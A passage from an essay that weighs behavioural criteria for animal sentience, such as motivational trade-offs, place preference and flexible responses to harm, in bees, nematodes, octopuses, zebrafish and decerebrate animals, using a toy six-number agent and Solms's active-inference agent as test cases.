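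The main result is in dispute. Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda, in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, re-analysed the data and found no support for the original conclusion. They accept that the bees relied on internal representations of the feeders, but they also require a statistical interaction between heat and sugar, meaning that heat has a bigger effect in some sugar conditions than in others. They did not find a reliable one. Gibbons and colleagues replied that the critics had tested the wrong statistical model and that the correct one fits far better. In that model the interaction remains with or without the nine bees they had originally excluded, and also when one influential bee is removed. They also corrected their reported P value from 0.039 to 0.033. Read and Nityananda (2026), in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs*,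 were not persuaded. Because the P value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from 32 bees, a replication would be more useful than another re-analysis.

Suppose that the six-number agent's hunger is 1 and that place L holds 4 units of food. If place R holds 1 unit, a harm of 2 in L reduces how often the agent chooses L from 95% to 73%. If R also holds 4 units, the same harm reduces it from 50% to 12%. The harm lowers the value of L by 2 in both cases. It has a larger effect on choices when the alternative is good, as heat did for the bees, but in the agent this happens only because the choice formula flattens out near 100%. The usual statistical models of such choices allow for the flattening and would show no interaction, so the agent would fail a test that Gibbons and colleagues think their bees pass. But the test does little to rule out minimal agents in general, because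 a programmer could produce an interaction by multiplying the harm by the food on offer elsewhere.

### The common-currency hypothesis

Cabanac explained the rats' behaviour by proposing that pleasure and displeasure serve as a common currency. Cold air and a sweet drink differ physically, but one feels bad and the other feels good, so a rat can compare them and keep drinking as long as the experience feels good on balance. Cabanac and colleagues also cited evidence that some kinds of electrical brain stimulation are rewarding and never lead to satiety. Such stimulation seems to signal reward in general rather than the satisfaction of a particular need.

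Inferring feeling from this behaviour relies on an analogy with humans. According to *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), pleasure and pain let humans weigh, for example, cold against exertion or sweetness against sourness, and the same behaviour in an animal plausibly has the same cause. The analogy is weaker for lizards, bumblebees and hermit crabs than for rats, whose brains are more like ours.

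A smooth trade-off like the rats' is fairly good evidence that the animal compares things on a single scale, but much poorer evidence that the scale is one of feeling, because the agent's value U is also a single scale. Experiments on people might help. Vision researchers can study how people respond to images they are not aware of seeing, for instance in patients with blindsight, who respond to objects they report not seeing. Researchers could similarly test whether people still make good trade-offs when they are unaware of the harm or the reward. Brown and Birch are unsure whether anyone has studied this, and note that researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious states of this kind.

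In an earlier commentary on the eight criteria, Simon Brown questioned whether pain helps with trade-offs at all, suggesting that it captures attention and so makes it harder to consider anything else. Someone deciding whether to have an operation, for example, will probably think more clearly if a scan revealed the problem than if it is causing severe pain. Experiments support this. People in pain do worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at judging whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. They also take more risks and give too much weight to ending their present pain. If pain only determined how much weight damage gets against other considerations, it should not distort the comparison in this way.

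Brown and Birch reply that pain could disrupt deliberation and still drive an older, quicker kind of choice, in which the stronger feeling pushes the animal one way or the other. Animals that cannot deliberate might depend on this kind of choice. On this account, trade-offs remain a possible sign of sentience, but experimenters should look for a different pattern. Cabanac was impressed by smooth, consistent rates of exchange, but if pain works by seizing attention, the rate might depend on whether the animal is in pain while it chooses. Bees standing on a hot surface might then demand more sugar than bees choosing from memory. This prediction is uncertain, because people sometimes accept a larger pain now to avoid dreading a smaller one later.

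### A trade-off in a worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. To test for trade-offs, an experimenter places a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worms and a source of diacetyl, an odour that usually indicates food. Copper is toxic, and concentrated fructose can dry the worms out. The worms are more likely to cross when the odour is stronger or the barrier weaker.

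Hunger makes worms much more likely to leave a ring of fructose. *Multisensory Integration in Caenorhabditis elegans in Comparison to Mammals* (Yu, Xue and Chen, 2022) describes an experiment in which almost no worms left in the first 15 minutes, but almost 80% left after five hours of starvation. *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior* reports that 30 minutes without food is enough to make more worms leave, and that the effect is stronger after three hours than after one. A gut infection can override the effect of hunger, according to *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*.

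The main steps from barrier and odour to movement are as follows. The neurons have three-letter names, and most of those involved come in pairs.

1. The sensory neurons ASH respond to the fructose, and the sensory neurons AWA respond to the diacetyl.
2. ASH excites AVA, which drives backward movement, while AWA works against this. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* describes a test with glycerol, another repellent. A two-second puff excited AVA for a long time, but the effect was much weaker with diacetyl in the surrounding liquid. When the experimenters reduced AVA's receptors for an inhibitory chemical, GABA, the diacetyl no longer made a difference.
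3. The balance between the signals for advancing and retreating determines whether the worm goes forward, turns or backs away.
4. In a well-fed worm, a further neuron, RIM, releases a chemical called tyramine, which strengthens the signal from ASH. Ghosh, Sanders and Hong (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, identified this influence. ASH and RIM form a feedback loop, so the harm signal builds up and the worm tends to turn back.
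5. In a hungry worm the loop is less active, which weakens the harm signal. Other signals make AWA more sensitive to food odours, and the worm is more likely to cross.

The worm's choice depends roughly on a weighted sum of attraction and repulsion, and hunger changes the weights. According to Brown and Birch, some of these choices need only three neurons: two sensory neurons and an interneuron (a neuron that links others) that receives signals from both.

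Researchers have studied a similar choice by disabling neurons one at a time. Hungry worms take longer than fed ones to stop when they meet dilute octanol, a repellent odour. Zalucki and colleagues brought together the experiments that explain the difference. Worms without the pair of sensory neurons called ASH ignore dilute octanol, whether hungry or fed. Activating ASH with light makes worms retreat, but hungry and fed worms then behave alike, so something other than ASH must account for the effect of hunger. ASH and another pair of sensory neurons, AWC, both send signals to an interneuron called AIB. After experimenters destroyed AIB, hungry worms stopped as promptly as fed ones. AIB connects to the neurons RIM and AVA.

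Zalucki and colleagues conclude that these five types of neuron are necessary and sufficient for the trade-off. The experiments do not quite establish this, because nobody had tested the roles of RIM and AVA with octanol itself. It is also debatable whether slow stopping counts as a trade-off when the hungry worm has no food nearby to gain. Still, the circuit is very simple. Zalucki and colleagues compare it to the circuit for a stretch reflex in the mammalian spinal cord, where different sensory neurons also converge on layers of interneurons. Because an isolated spinal cord is presumably not conscious, they conclude that a trade-off is not a criterion for experience in worms.

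*The conscious nematode* counts the worm as meeting five of the eight criteria, two more than Elizabeth Irvine did. On a simple tally, that would place it in the same grade as true crabs. According to the paper, Irvine assumed that the worm is not conscious and inferred that nociceptors, trade-offs and associative learning are invalid markers.

Brown and Birch do not accept that inference, since nobody can rule out that the worm is sentient, but they think the circuit makes the worm's trade-offs poor evidence of sentience. Diacetyl attracts the worm directly, and nothing in the circuit suggests that the worm represents the food that the smell usually accompanies. Hermit crabs, by contrast, judge a shell's size, weight, fit and colour by sight, touch or memory, even when the type of shell is unfamiliar. The worm also has only two pairs of neurons for attractive airborne odours, so one odour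 can interfere with the detection of another and make the worm's choices inconsistent. But worms and crabs may differ less than this suggests. Zalucki and colleagues cite an experiment in which worms learned the way to food in a T-shaped maze and still took the right route after the food cues had gone.

### Seven mechanisms, and where the agent fits

Because so many processes can produce a trade-off, Brown and Birch list seven candidates. Four involve sentience and three do not.

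| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Sentience involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal explicitly considers good and bad experiences along with other information | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad experiences at once, and their relative strength on a common scale settles the action | Yes |
| Attention capture | Motivations compete before they reach consciousness, and the animal feels and acts on only the winner | Yes |
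| Affectively learned habits | Feelings trained the choice in the past, though the animal need not feel anything when it chooses | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states compete and suppress one another, as when hunger dampens the worm's response to harm | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | Reinforcement learning trained the choice with a reward signal that the animal did not feel | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution built an inflexible response to particular inputs, as in the parasitoid wasp | No |

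Several of these could operate in the same animal, and Brown and Birch do not claim that the list is complete.

The six-number agent learns by reinforcement, which is consistent with both unconsciously and affectively learned habits. The two differ in whether the reward signal is felt, which the criterion was supposed to help determine. The agent presumably feels nothing, but neither its choices nor its formulas show this. People classify it as non-sentient because they already believe that short programs do not feel.

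The agent's trade-offs are not quite habits either, because a habit changes through retraining, whereas the agent's choices change as soon as its hunger does. In this respect they are closer to automatic affective competition, in which several goods and bads are compared on one scale at the moment of choice, but the agent does this without feeling. The table has no row for a common currency without feeling. This is a serious gap, because the common currency was the reason trade-offs seemed to be evidence of feeling.

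The agent, too, arguably follows a fixed decision rule, like the wasp's but written by a programmer rather than produced by evolution. Its stored numbers change with experience, but the formula that combines them does not, and the agent still makes trade-offs when its learning is removed.

Brown and Birch suggest experiments to tell the mechanisms apart, such as checking whether a harm disrupts an animal's performance on a demanding task. This test could distinguish attention capture from calm deliberation, but it would be less useful for distinguishing attention capture from unconscious capture. In both, one motivation shuts out another, and they differ mainly in whether the dominant motivation is felt.

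### When researchers know the circuit

In a 2026 commentary on Birch's criteria, the neurogeneticist Björn Brembs argues that trade-offs tend to disappear once researchers know the circuit behind them. The worm's apparent weighing of hunger against the risk of drying out, for example, "reduces to a single inhibitory synapse". Brembs calls this an elemental account, which describes the parts, and thinks it discredits the molar account, which describes the behaviour as a whole. As neuroscience produces more such cases, any criterion that depends on how observers classify behaviour could also be discredited.

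Ghosh and colleagues found that RIM neurons strengthen the harm signal with a chemical that acts outside the synapses, which is hard to reconcile with a single-synapse account. But even with this correction, the worm's circuit is simple enough for the objection to hold.

The commentary's example is courtship in fruit flies. In *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues found that dopamine reduces a male's perception of threats as courtship progresses. Brembs (2024) explains the mechanism in *What is a decision?*. Early in courtship, a looming shadow activates visual neurons called LC16, which indirectly inhibit the neurons that promote courtship, and the male stops courting and freezes or tries to escape. As mating approaches, dopamine neurons become more active and inhibit LC16, until the shadow no longer interrupts him. On this interpretation,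 the threat no longer affects the male's behaviour, so he has only one option and is not deciding that mating is worth the risk, although he seems to be.

Brembs makes the same argument about leeches. A leech normally crawls or swims away from a strong touch, but while it is feeding, serotonin blocks the signal from its touch-sensitive neurons and even the strongest touch does not make it leave. This is a poor example because the leech's behaviour is not much of a trade-off. Its choice to keep feeding does not vary with the severity of the harm, and an experimenter could discover that without knowing anything about its neurons.

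The fly is a better example, but dopamine builds up gradually during courtship. If dopamine lets through less of the threat signal as mating gets nearer, the threat gets less and less weight, which is one way of weighing it against mating.

For food and harm, the six-number agent uses hF − N. A variant that turns down the harm signal when hungry, somewhat as the worm does, could use F − N/h. In the earlier trade-off test, where L held 5 more units of food than R, both agents are indifferent when the harm equals 5h. At every level of hunger and harm they prefer the same place, though not equally strongly. At a hunger of 2 and a harm of 6, for example, the original chooses L 98% of the time and the variant 88%. An observer would record much the same trade-off in both, although someone who looked inside might say that one agent values food more when hungry and the other merely ignores part of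 the harm.

Finding a simple circuit behind a trade-off can therefore rule out the claim that the animal represented its options and balanced them, which Brown and Birch require for a trade-off to be motivational. The behaviour still counts as a trade-off, so the worm may well make behavioural trade-offs that are not motivational in Brown and Birch's sense.

Finding the circuit behind a trade-off does not by itself discredit the trade-off as evidence of sentience. Human choices between pain and reward also depend on circuits, and a complete map of them would not show that people feel no pain. Zalucki and colleagues move towards a more radical view by questioning whether experience helps to explain a behaviour at all once its neural basis has been described. Anyone who agrees with them should give up behavioural criteria for every species, including humans.

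If three neurons are enough for a trade-off, the behaviour needs very little machinery and is weaker evidence of feeling in the worm. It is also somewhat weaker evidence in crabs and bees, because nobody has traced their trade-offs neuron by neuron and a similarly simple circuit might have evolved in them. Bees can choose a feeder by the remembered value of its colour, which the worm's barrier circuit cannot do, but the six-number agent also chooses by remembered values.

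## Learned place avoidance and place preference

Two standard experiments test whether an animal remembers how it fared in a place. One tests for conditioned place avoidance, which the six-number agent showed when it stayed away from L after the harm there had gone. The other tests for conditioned place preference, in which an animal receives a reward or pain relief in one compartment of a tank and later spends more time there. Mathur, Lau and Guo (2011), in *Conditioned place preference behavior in zebrafish*, describe the usual three steps. The experimenters record which of two visually distinct compartments a fish prefers, give it a drug in one, and record its preference again. A single exposure to the drug can change the preference.

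Withdrawing from a harmful stimulus is much weaker evidence of feeling than learned place avoidance. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe an experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acetic acid but not from a gentle touch. A severed arm could not learn to avoid a chamber with striped walls, because an animal has to connect what it saw with what happened to it and act on that connection later, when the stimulus is gone. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, nevertheless warn that avoidance may come from nociception, fear, learning or reflexes. The six-number agent shows that place avoidance requires very little learning.

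Schnell and colleagues, who include several of the 2021 reviewers, have since tightened the criterion for associative learning. It now excludes the simplest conditioning, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm. It gives extra weight to forms of learning that researchers have tentatively linked to sentience in humans, such as learning which action brings a result, or relearning after the results have swapped. The change is sensible, but it doesn't exclude the agent, because the agent learns from the results of its own choices. If a harm of 4 moved from L to R after the agent had visited L three times, the agent would favour L again after four visits to R.

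### Octopuses, acid and lidocaine

In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook published a place-preference experiment on Bock's pygmy octopus. The tank had two end chambers, one with spotted walls and one with striped walls. On the first day each octopus explored freely for 15 minutes, and Crook recorded which chamber it preferred. On the second day each octopus spent 20 minutes shut in each chamber. Before each stay, Crook lightly sedated it and injected dilute acetic acid, harmless saline or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into an arm. Five to six hours later the octopuses explored the tank again. Each of the four groups had seven or eight animals.

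| Group | Injection before the preferred chamber | Injection before the other chamber | Later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline only | Saline | Saline (given first) | No clear change |
| Acid | Acid | Saline (given first) | Avoided the chamber they had preferred |
| Acid, then lidocaine | Acid (given first) | Lidocaine | Preferred the other chamber |
| Saline, then lidocaine | Saline (given first) | Lidocaine | No clear change |

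Crook injected the octopuses outside the chambers, and they did not enter until 15 minutes after they had recovered from sedation. They were therefore avoiding a place where they had been while the acid was still acting, rather than the place where they were injected. During that time, all of them groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped off a small patch of skin. In recordings from the nerves between arm and brain, the acid produced activity for more than half an hour, and lidocaine quickly stopped it. Octopuses without acid in their arms showed no preference for lidocaine, so it was not simply a pleasant drug.

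In Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook argues that to learn this, the octopuses had to compare the experience with their usual pain-free state and decide which was better, and that "there's a lot of conscious processing that has to happen". But the six-number agent can learn the same thing in one session. After one visit to a chamber with a harm of 4, it stores a harm of 2 and chooses the other chamber 88% of the time. It would avoid the first chamber even if the harm had begun elsewhere, because it records whatever it encounters during a visit. The difficulty of the task is therefore not a good reason to think the octopuses were in pain, though they may well have been.

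Schnell and colleagues point out a further weakness in the evidence that octopuses value pain relief. The octopuses that received acid and then lidocaine had been in their preferred chamber with acid in an arm, and acid alone was enough to make other octopuses avoid that chamber. With only two end chambers, avoiding one looks the same as preferring the other. To distinguish these, Crook would have needed another group that received acid, then saline instead of lidocaine, and then spent 20 minutes in the other chamber. Schnell and colleagues therefore find the place avoidance convincing but have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief. Nobody has tested whether other cephalopods do.

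The extra group would show whether lidocaine made a difference, but an agent that stores nothing about relief could still pass the test. Suppose the acid causes a harm of 4, lidocaine removes that harm, and the agent stores only the harm it meets in each chamber. After one visit to each chamber, it chooses the one with lidocaine 88% of the time. With saline instead of lidocaine, the harm is 4 in both chambers, and the agent chooses each half the time. Lidocaine changes the agent's choices only because the agent avoids the chamber with more harm. A preference for a place with a painkiller may therefore add less evidence beyond place avoidance than Birch and colleagues suggested when they singled out the valuing of pain relief as particularly compelling.

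The results of experiments with painkillers also depend on whether the drug works in the species being tested. In *Assessing local anesthesia in Octopus bimaculoides to provide analgesia*, Copio, Schulz and Ragsdale (2026) found that another species of octopus changed how it moved and held its arms after surgery. The local anaesthetic didn't help, and the changes disappeared within 72 hours whatever treatment the animals had received. Injured bees show no special preference for morphine, but Browning and Birch point out that there is no particular reason to expect morphine to be a good painkiller for insects.

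### Drugs with no nutritional value

Experimenters can also give drugs to healthy animals, which have no injury to relieve. Solms and colleagues distinguish ordinary place preference, in which a place reliably supplies something the animal needs, such as food, from hedonic place preference, in which it supplies a substance that meets no nutritional need, such as cocaine or nicotine. They accept that the ordinary kind can be explained without consciousness, because evolution has programmed the animal to follow nutrients and it learns the place through repetition. But natural selection did not program zebrafish to look for cocaine, so the intuitive explanation is that they return to it because they like the feeling.

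Zebrafish do develop such preferences. Kedikian, Faillace and Bernabeu (2013), in *Behavioral and Molecular Analysis of Nicotine-Conditioned Place Preference in Zebrafish*, used a tank with a light-brown half and a white half. Before training, the fish spent about 378 of 600 seconds in the brown half. On each of the next three days, 21 fish spent 20 minutes in the brown half, then 20 minutes in the white half with nicotine in the water. On the fifth day, in water without nicotine, their preference had shifted towards the white half significantly more than that of 15 fish never given nicotine.

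Nicotine can reduce anxiety, so the fish might merely have become less afraid of the white half. To check this, the team gave another 12 fish nicotine in the brown half on two days and in the white half on one, and found no significant shift. This counts against the anxiety explanation, but not decisively, because these fish had nicotine in the white half only once instead of three times.

Kedikian and colleagues also mention earlier work in which zebrafish still preferred the nicotine side after a long period without the drug. Ortiz, Rocco and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same procedure in *Nicotine-induced conditioned place preference involves dynamic changes in DNA methylation and hydroxymethylation* and found that the training changed chemical marks on the DNA of neurons in the fish's reward circuit. This circuit resembles the dopamine system through which addictive drugs act in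 mammals. Solms and colleagues add that all vertebrates have separate brain circuits for eating out of hunger and eating for taste, and that people report pleasure in connection with the second. The case for sentience in fish thus rests partly on anatomy, and the place preference is consistent with that anatomy.

A drug preference could also arise without consciousness or a specific instinct. A zebrafish could learn to prefer cocaine if evolution gave it a general-purpose learning signal that cocaine happens to trigger. The six-number agent can learn a similar preference. Suppose L makes its food sensor read 6 without supplying any food, and R is empty. After three visits the agent has a stored food value of 5.25 for L, and at a hunger of 1 it chooses L 99% of the time, although it was not programmed to seek false food readings. Calling such a preference "hedonic" assumes that pleasure attracts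 the animal, but the behaviour shows only that the animal returns to something that does not feed it.

### The Kathmandu poll and the three-need agent

In 2024 many leading researchers on animal and artificial consciousness were among the 27 invited participants at a conference in Kathmandu. They included Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, who both worked on the eight criteria, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. In a straw poll, participants chose the single test they thought provided the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious, and hedonic place preference received the most votes. This test is not among the eight criteria, which count a preference for a drug only if the animal is injured and the drug is a painkiller or anaesthetic. Solms and colleagues stress that the poll was informal and does not make this the best test.

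The result interested the researchers because they are building an artificial agent that they hope will feel. They wanted their peers to agree in advance on how to judge it, so that nobody could change the criteria afterwards.

Their agent lives in a very simple virtual world and must meet three needs to "survive". Other parts of the software simulate the world and the agent's body, but the agent has no access to their true state. At each step it receives a limited set of sensor readings and sends back an action. It infers from the readings which need is most pressing and which plan is most likely to meet it. It then follows that plan flexibly, while dealing with its other needs in fixed, routine ways.

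The readings and actions make up the agent's Markov blanket, a statistical term for the variables that separate a system from everything outside it. For anyone who knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside, and the reverse is also true:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

The agent's simulated body counts as part of the outside world. The agent has only an internal model of that body, so it can be wrong about its own needs.

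A place preference experiment would exploit this. Suppose certain signals have reliably accompanied the satisfaction of one need, and an experimenter now produces them in a place that satisfies no need. The agent would infer that it could meet the need there, give that need priority, and go there. The signals would then lead it to infer that it was approaching its preferred state, so it would keep coming back until the unmet need grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

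This is a prediction. Solms and colleagues report no completed test and discuss the steps above as an interpretation of "putative results".

They also explain why evolution would leave animals prone to the same mistake. A human brain of about 1.5 kilograms has to infer the state of a 70-kilogram body with some 30 trillion cells through about 10 million sensory neurons. More accurate senses would make the mistake less likely, but a simpler model uses less energy and is usually good enough for survival.

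### Two imagined agents without feeling

Solms and colleagues expect critics to object that such an experiment would merely hijack a programmed reward signal. They reply that human addiction also fits that description, and that it is unreasonable to demand behaviour with no mechanism behind it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a hijacked signal rules out feeling, but it gives no positive reason to think the agent feels. They base their positive case on the agent's mechanism.

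Solms and colleagues imagine two agents without feeling to show that the behaviour is not enough to establish feeling. The first has no felt uncertainty. It detects at once that the "cocaine" place provides no nutrition and stops going there, so it fails the test. The second also lacks uncertainty and experience, but its faulty sensor registers the cocaine as nutritious, so it passes the test and soon runs out of fuel. They conclude that passing the test gives no concrete information about whether an agent has experiences, and that we should look instead at how the agent produces the behaviour. They would even do without the trick. If something gently pushed their agent away from its preferred state and it had to infer its condition under uncertainty, they would consider that as good a case of feeling as a place preference.

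This is an odd outcome for people who wanted an agreed test to keep the criteria from changing, though they admit early on that the test may lead to a dead end. They are right about the behaviour, and small changes to the six-number agent confirm it.

Suppose the imagined agent with the faulty sensor chooses between L, which again makes its food sensor read 6 without supplying food, and R, which supplies 1 unit of real food. Once it has visited both often enough to store values of 6 and 1, it chooses L 99% of the time at a hunger of 1. Hunger multiplies the stored values, so the agent prefers L even more strongly as it starves. If it instead learned the value of food from how much its hunger fell, L would never acquire any value, and the agent would behave like the one that fails the test.

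Solms and colleagues predict that their own agent would fall in between, returning to the useless place for a while and then giving up. Adding one number for each place, called trust, can produce this behaviour. The agent multiplies the stored food by trust, which starts at 1 and falls by a tenth after every visit that leaves hunger no lower. If hunger stays at 1, the agent's chance of choosing L falls from 99% to 75% after ten visits to L and to 50% after seventeen, and from then on the agent favours the real food. An observer would see it seek the fake food, persist and finally stop, although nothing in it represents a probability or a degree of confidence.

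### What active inference and felt uncertainty add

The six-number agent already acts on stored estimates that can be wrong, such as an estimate of harm at a place where the harm is gone. Its mistakes are only about places, because it reads its hunger and injury exactly. The agent designed by Solms and colleagues can also be mistaken about its own body. This difference would disappear if the six-number agent estimated its hunger from an unreliable gauge. It would then act on false information about its body too, and the gauge readings and its actions would form a Markov blanket in the same sense.

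Active inference, the framework behind the three-need agent, makes a more substantial addition, which is to favour plans that reduce uncertainty. An active inference agent has a model that predicts its sensor readings, and it scores each plan by a quantity called expected free energy. A plan scores better the more likely it is to lead to preferred states and to reduce the agent's uncertainty. The six-number agent does not take uncertainty into account. It stores a harm of 2 both after a single visit to a place with a harm of 4 and after many visits to a place with a harm of 2, so it treats the two places alike. An active inference agent could assign much more uncertainty to the first place, which would improve the score of a plan to revisit it.

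Behaviour of this kind does not depend on active inference, though. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour simulated an agent that is uncertain whether it is injured and probes its body until it is certain enough to act. It does this to maximise an ordinary numerical reward.

So the important word is "felt". Solms and colleagues propose that the agent's changing confidence that it will survive is the physical form of its feelings. They give three reasons why such a state would be an experience:

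- It is good or bad from the agent's point of view. A lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building, but not for the universe.
- It has a distinct quality, because the agent has to keep each need separate from the others.
- It is selective, since only the need with priority is felt. A lecturer with a filling bladder may notice it only when the lecture ends.

On their view, a feeling is simply a state with these features, and there must be something it is like to be any system that has such states. An agent with perfect access to its own condition could not have a subjective point of view, because it would just observe events as they happen.

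The argument is weakest in its use of the word "subjective". When a spam filter gives a message a 60% chance of being junk, its estimate is subjective in the sense that it depends on the filter's own limited information, but few people would infer that the filter feels unsure. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that they begin with a rather limited sense of the word, and they also require valence, distinct needs and priorities, which a spam filter lacks. Still, each of these requirements describes how the agent processes information, and whether such processing amounts to experience is in dispute. The gap between the two is clearer in the current version of the agent, which, according to a technical note in the paper, does not represent or observe its uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of the agent's probability estimates, and it mainly drives the search for information.

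Their confidence varies as well. In one passage they write that such agents "may plausibly be said to feel something", but in the conclusion they write that a misled agent "will indeed have the subjective feelings" that go with its mistaken belief. Sinmez and colleagues are more cautious. If an artificial system can carry out a function, and there is no independent evidence that the system has experiences, they count the function as evidence of information processing or control, but not as sufficient evidence of feeling. They don't assume that the system is unconscious.

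Ordinary pain is also hard to fit into the theory. Someone with a cracked rib may know exactly what is wrong and how long it will take to heal, but the rib still hurts. Solms and colleagues could answer that the relevant uncertainty is in the nervous system's own estimates, which a diagnosis does not change. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would need to measure this uncertainty in an animal and show that pain rises and falls with it.

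The theory also seems to require very little machinery. Adding a margin of error to each of the agent's six stored numbers would give it twelve. Estimates of hunger and injury from unreliable gauges, each with its own margin of error, would bring the total to sixteen. The agent would also need rules for keeping its needs separate, giving one of them priority and checking places it was unsure about, but the whole program would still be short. Solms and colleagues call their own architecture relatively simple, so they might accept that this agent feels. Anyone who shares their theory but rejects that conclusion has to say what else feeling requires. A place preference experiment could not reveal this, because agents that do not track uncertainty can behave in the same way.

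## Flexible responses to harm without awareness

After experimenters cut a rat's spinal cord off from the brain, the cord can still learn to hold a leg up to avoid shocks. The cord is living nervous tissue, so it can't be rejected as a counterexample the way the six-number agent can, for not being alive and having no nervous system. Mason and Lavery (2022) collected many such cases in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* to find out which behaviours should not count as evidence that fish feel pain.

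"Flexible" can mean several things. A response may vary with the animal's state, as when a hungry animal accepts food it would otherwise refuse. It may depend on which of several stimuli is present. It may change through learning. Or it may be an action new to the animal, such as pressing a lever. The first three clearly occur in living things that presumably feel nothing, but there is little evidence that the last does.

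### Mason and Lavery's method of exclusion

Mason and Lavery take four kinds of subject that hardly anyone considers sentient, list what they can do, and stop treating those behaviours as signs of sentience. The subjects are spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate mammals and birds. They call these S.P.U.D. subjects, because a sceptic could accept that a fish does everything on the list and still think it "no more sentient than a potato". Treating each group as non-sentient requires a different assumption.

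Most biologists assume that consciousness needs a nervous system, which would rule out plants and single-celled organisms, but a few plant scientists disagree. František Baluška, for instance, has suggested that stressed plants produce anaesthetics such as ethylene to relieve their own pain. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, reply that ethylene acts more like a hormone and regulates growth throughout a plant's life, though they allow that the idea may be worth testing experimentally.

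The view that a spinal cord cannot feel on its own rests on the assumption that an animal with a brain needs that brain to feel. This leaves open whether animals without brains can feel. People with a severed spinal cord report no sensation from below the injury, which seems to support the assumption, but their reports come from the brain, and an isolated cord would have no means of reporting a feeling if it had one.

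Decerebrate animals have lost the cerebral hemispheres and the thalamus but keep most of the brainstem. Mason and Lavery assume that mammals and birds cannot be conscious without a cerebrum. Some research guidelines are based on the same assumption and do not require anaesthesia for further surgery on decerebrate animals, though they do for decorticate animals, which have lost only the cortex. Not everyone agrees with this distinction, and Mason and Lavery themselves find the experiments disturbing because the animals often undergo procedures that would hurt an intact animal.

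The unaware humans are asleep, anaesthetised, or exposed to stimuli that they report not noticing. Some may have been faintly aware, or may have been aware for a moment and then forgotten it. A deeper problem, which Mason and Lavery acknowledge, is that these people are sentient even if they are unaware of this particular stimulus, and a creature that was never aware of anything might be unable to do what they do.

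Since these assumptions could fail for different reasons, the case for excluding a behaviour is strongest when all four groups show it.

### Hunger, morphine and licked wounds

When experimenters apply a noxious stimulus to a decerebrate rat, it cries out, turns to the injured spot, licks or bites it, and may try to flee or attack. It therefore appears to meet much of the criterion of flexible self-protection. However, the neuroscientist Clifford Woolf noticed that his decerebrate rats went back to grooming as soon as the stimulus stopped, whereas intact rats keep licking the wound and avoid the experimenter.

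This result may depend on how long the stimulus lasts, so it might not show that prolonged wound-tending is the better sign. Formalin, an irritant, keeps acting after injection, and *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992) reports that the brainstem is enough to produce the whole behavioural response to it.

Hunger also changes how decerebrate rats respond to tastes. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren (1978) put taste substances directly into the rats' mouths. When the rats had gone without food, they swallowed a substance they had rejected when full, as intact rats did.

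Morphine makes decerebrate rats and rats with a severed spinal cord less likely to pull their tails away from a noxious stimulus. Mason and Lavery conclude that an effect of painkillers on responses to harm cannot distinguish pain from nociception. This conclusion is too broad, because in one of the experiments they cite, by Brenda Matthies and Keith Franklin, morphine did not reduce decerebrate rats' response to formalin, which causes a lasting injury. By Mason and Lavery's own method, morphine's effect on a withdrawal reflex is poor evidence of pain, but its effect on the response to a lasting injury may still be some evidence of it.

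Even plants respond to some anaesthetics. The leaves of the sensitive mimosa close when something touches them or a lit match comes near, and they react less after being sprayed with lidocaine. Draguhn and colleagues explain the similar effects of general anaesthetics by the drugs' action on channels and receptors in cell membranes, which organisms from bacteria to mammals have.

### Telling stimuli apart

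A mimosa that has stopped reacting to repeated drops of water will still close its leaves when a finger touches them. People with blindsight can say which of two objects is larger, or which way something is moving, more often than chance would predict, although they insist they are guessing. People with a similar condition called numbsense can identify where on the body they are being touched without consciously feeling the touch, so locating a stimulus on the body does not seem to require feeling it.

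These abilities have limits. A person with blindsight can reach around an unseen obstacle, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is presented. This is one reason Mason and Lavery suggest working memory as a more promising marker, along with some kinds of operant learning, reports of internal states and higher-order abilities such as remembering past events.

But decerebrate rats have some short-term memory too. In *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997), intact rats always licked more for strong sugar water than for weak. Decerebrate rats did so only when the experimenters alternated the two within a session, so the rats were comparing each drink with a recent one. If these rats feel nothing, some uses of short-term memory do not require feeling, and a test for sentience based on short-term memory would have to specify a more demanding use.

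### Learning that one thing predicts another

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. Decerebrate cats slowly learned that one tone came before a shock and another did not, and they blinked at the first. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the reversal. This is a problem for the stricter learning criterion that Schnell and colleagues proposed for cephalopods, because it gives extra weight to reversal learning.

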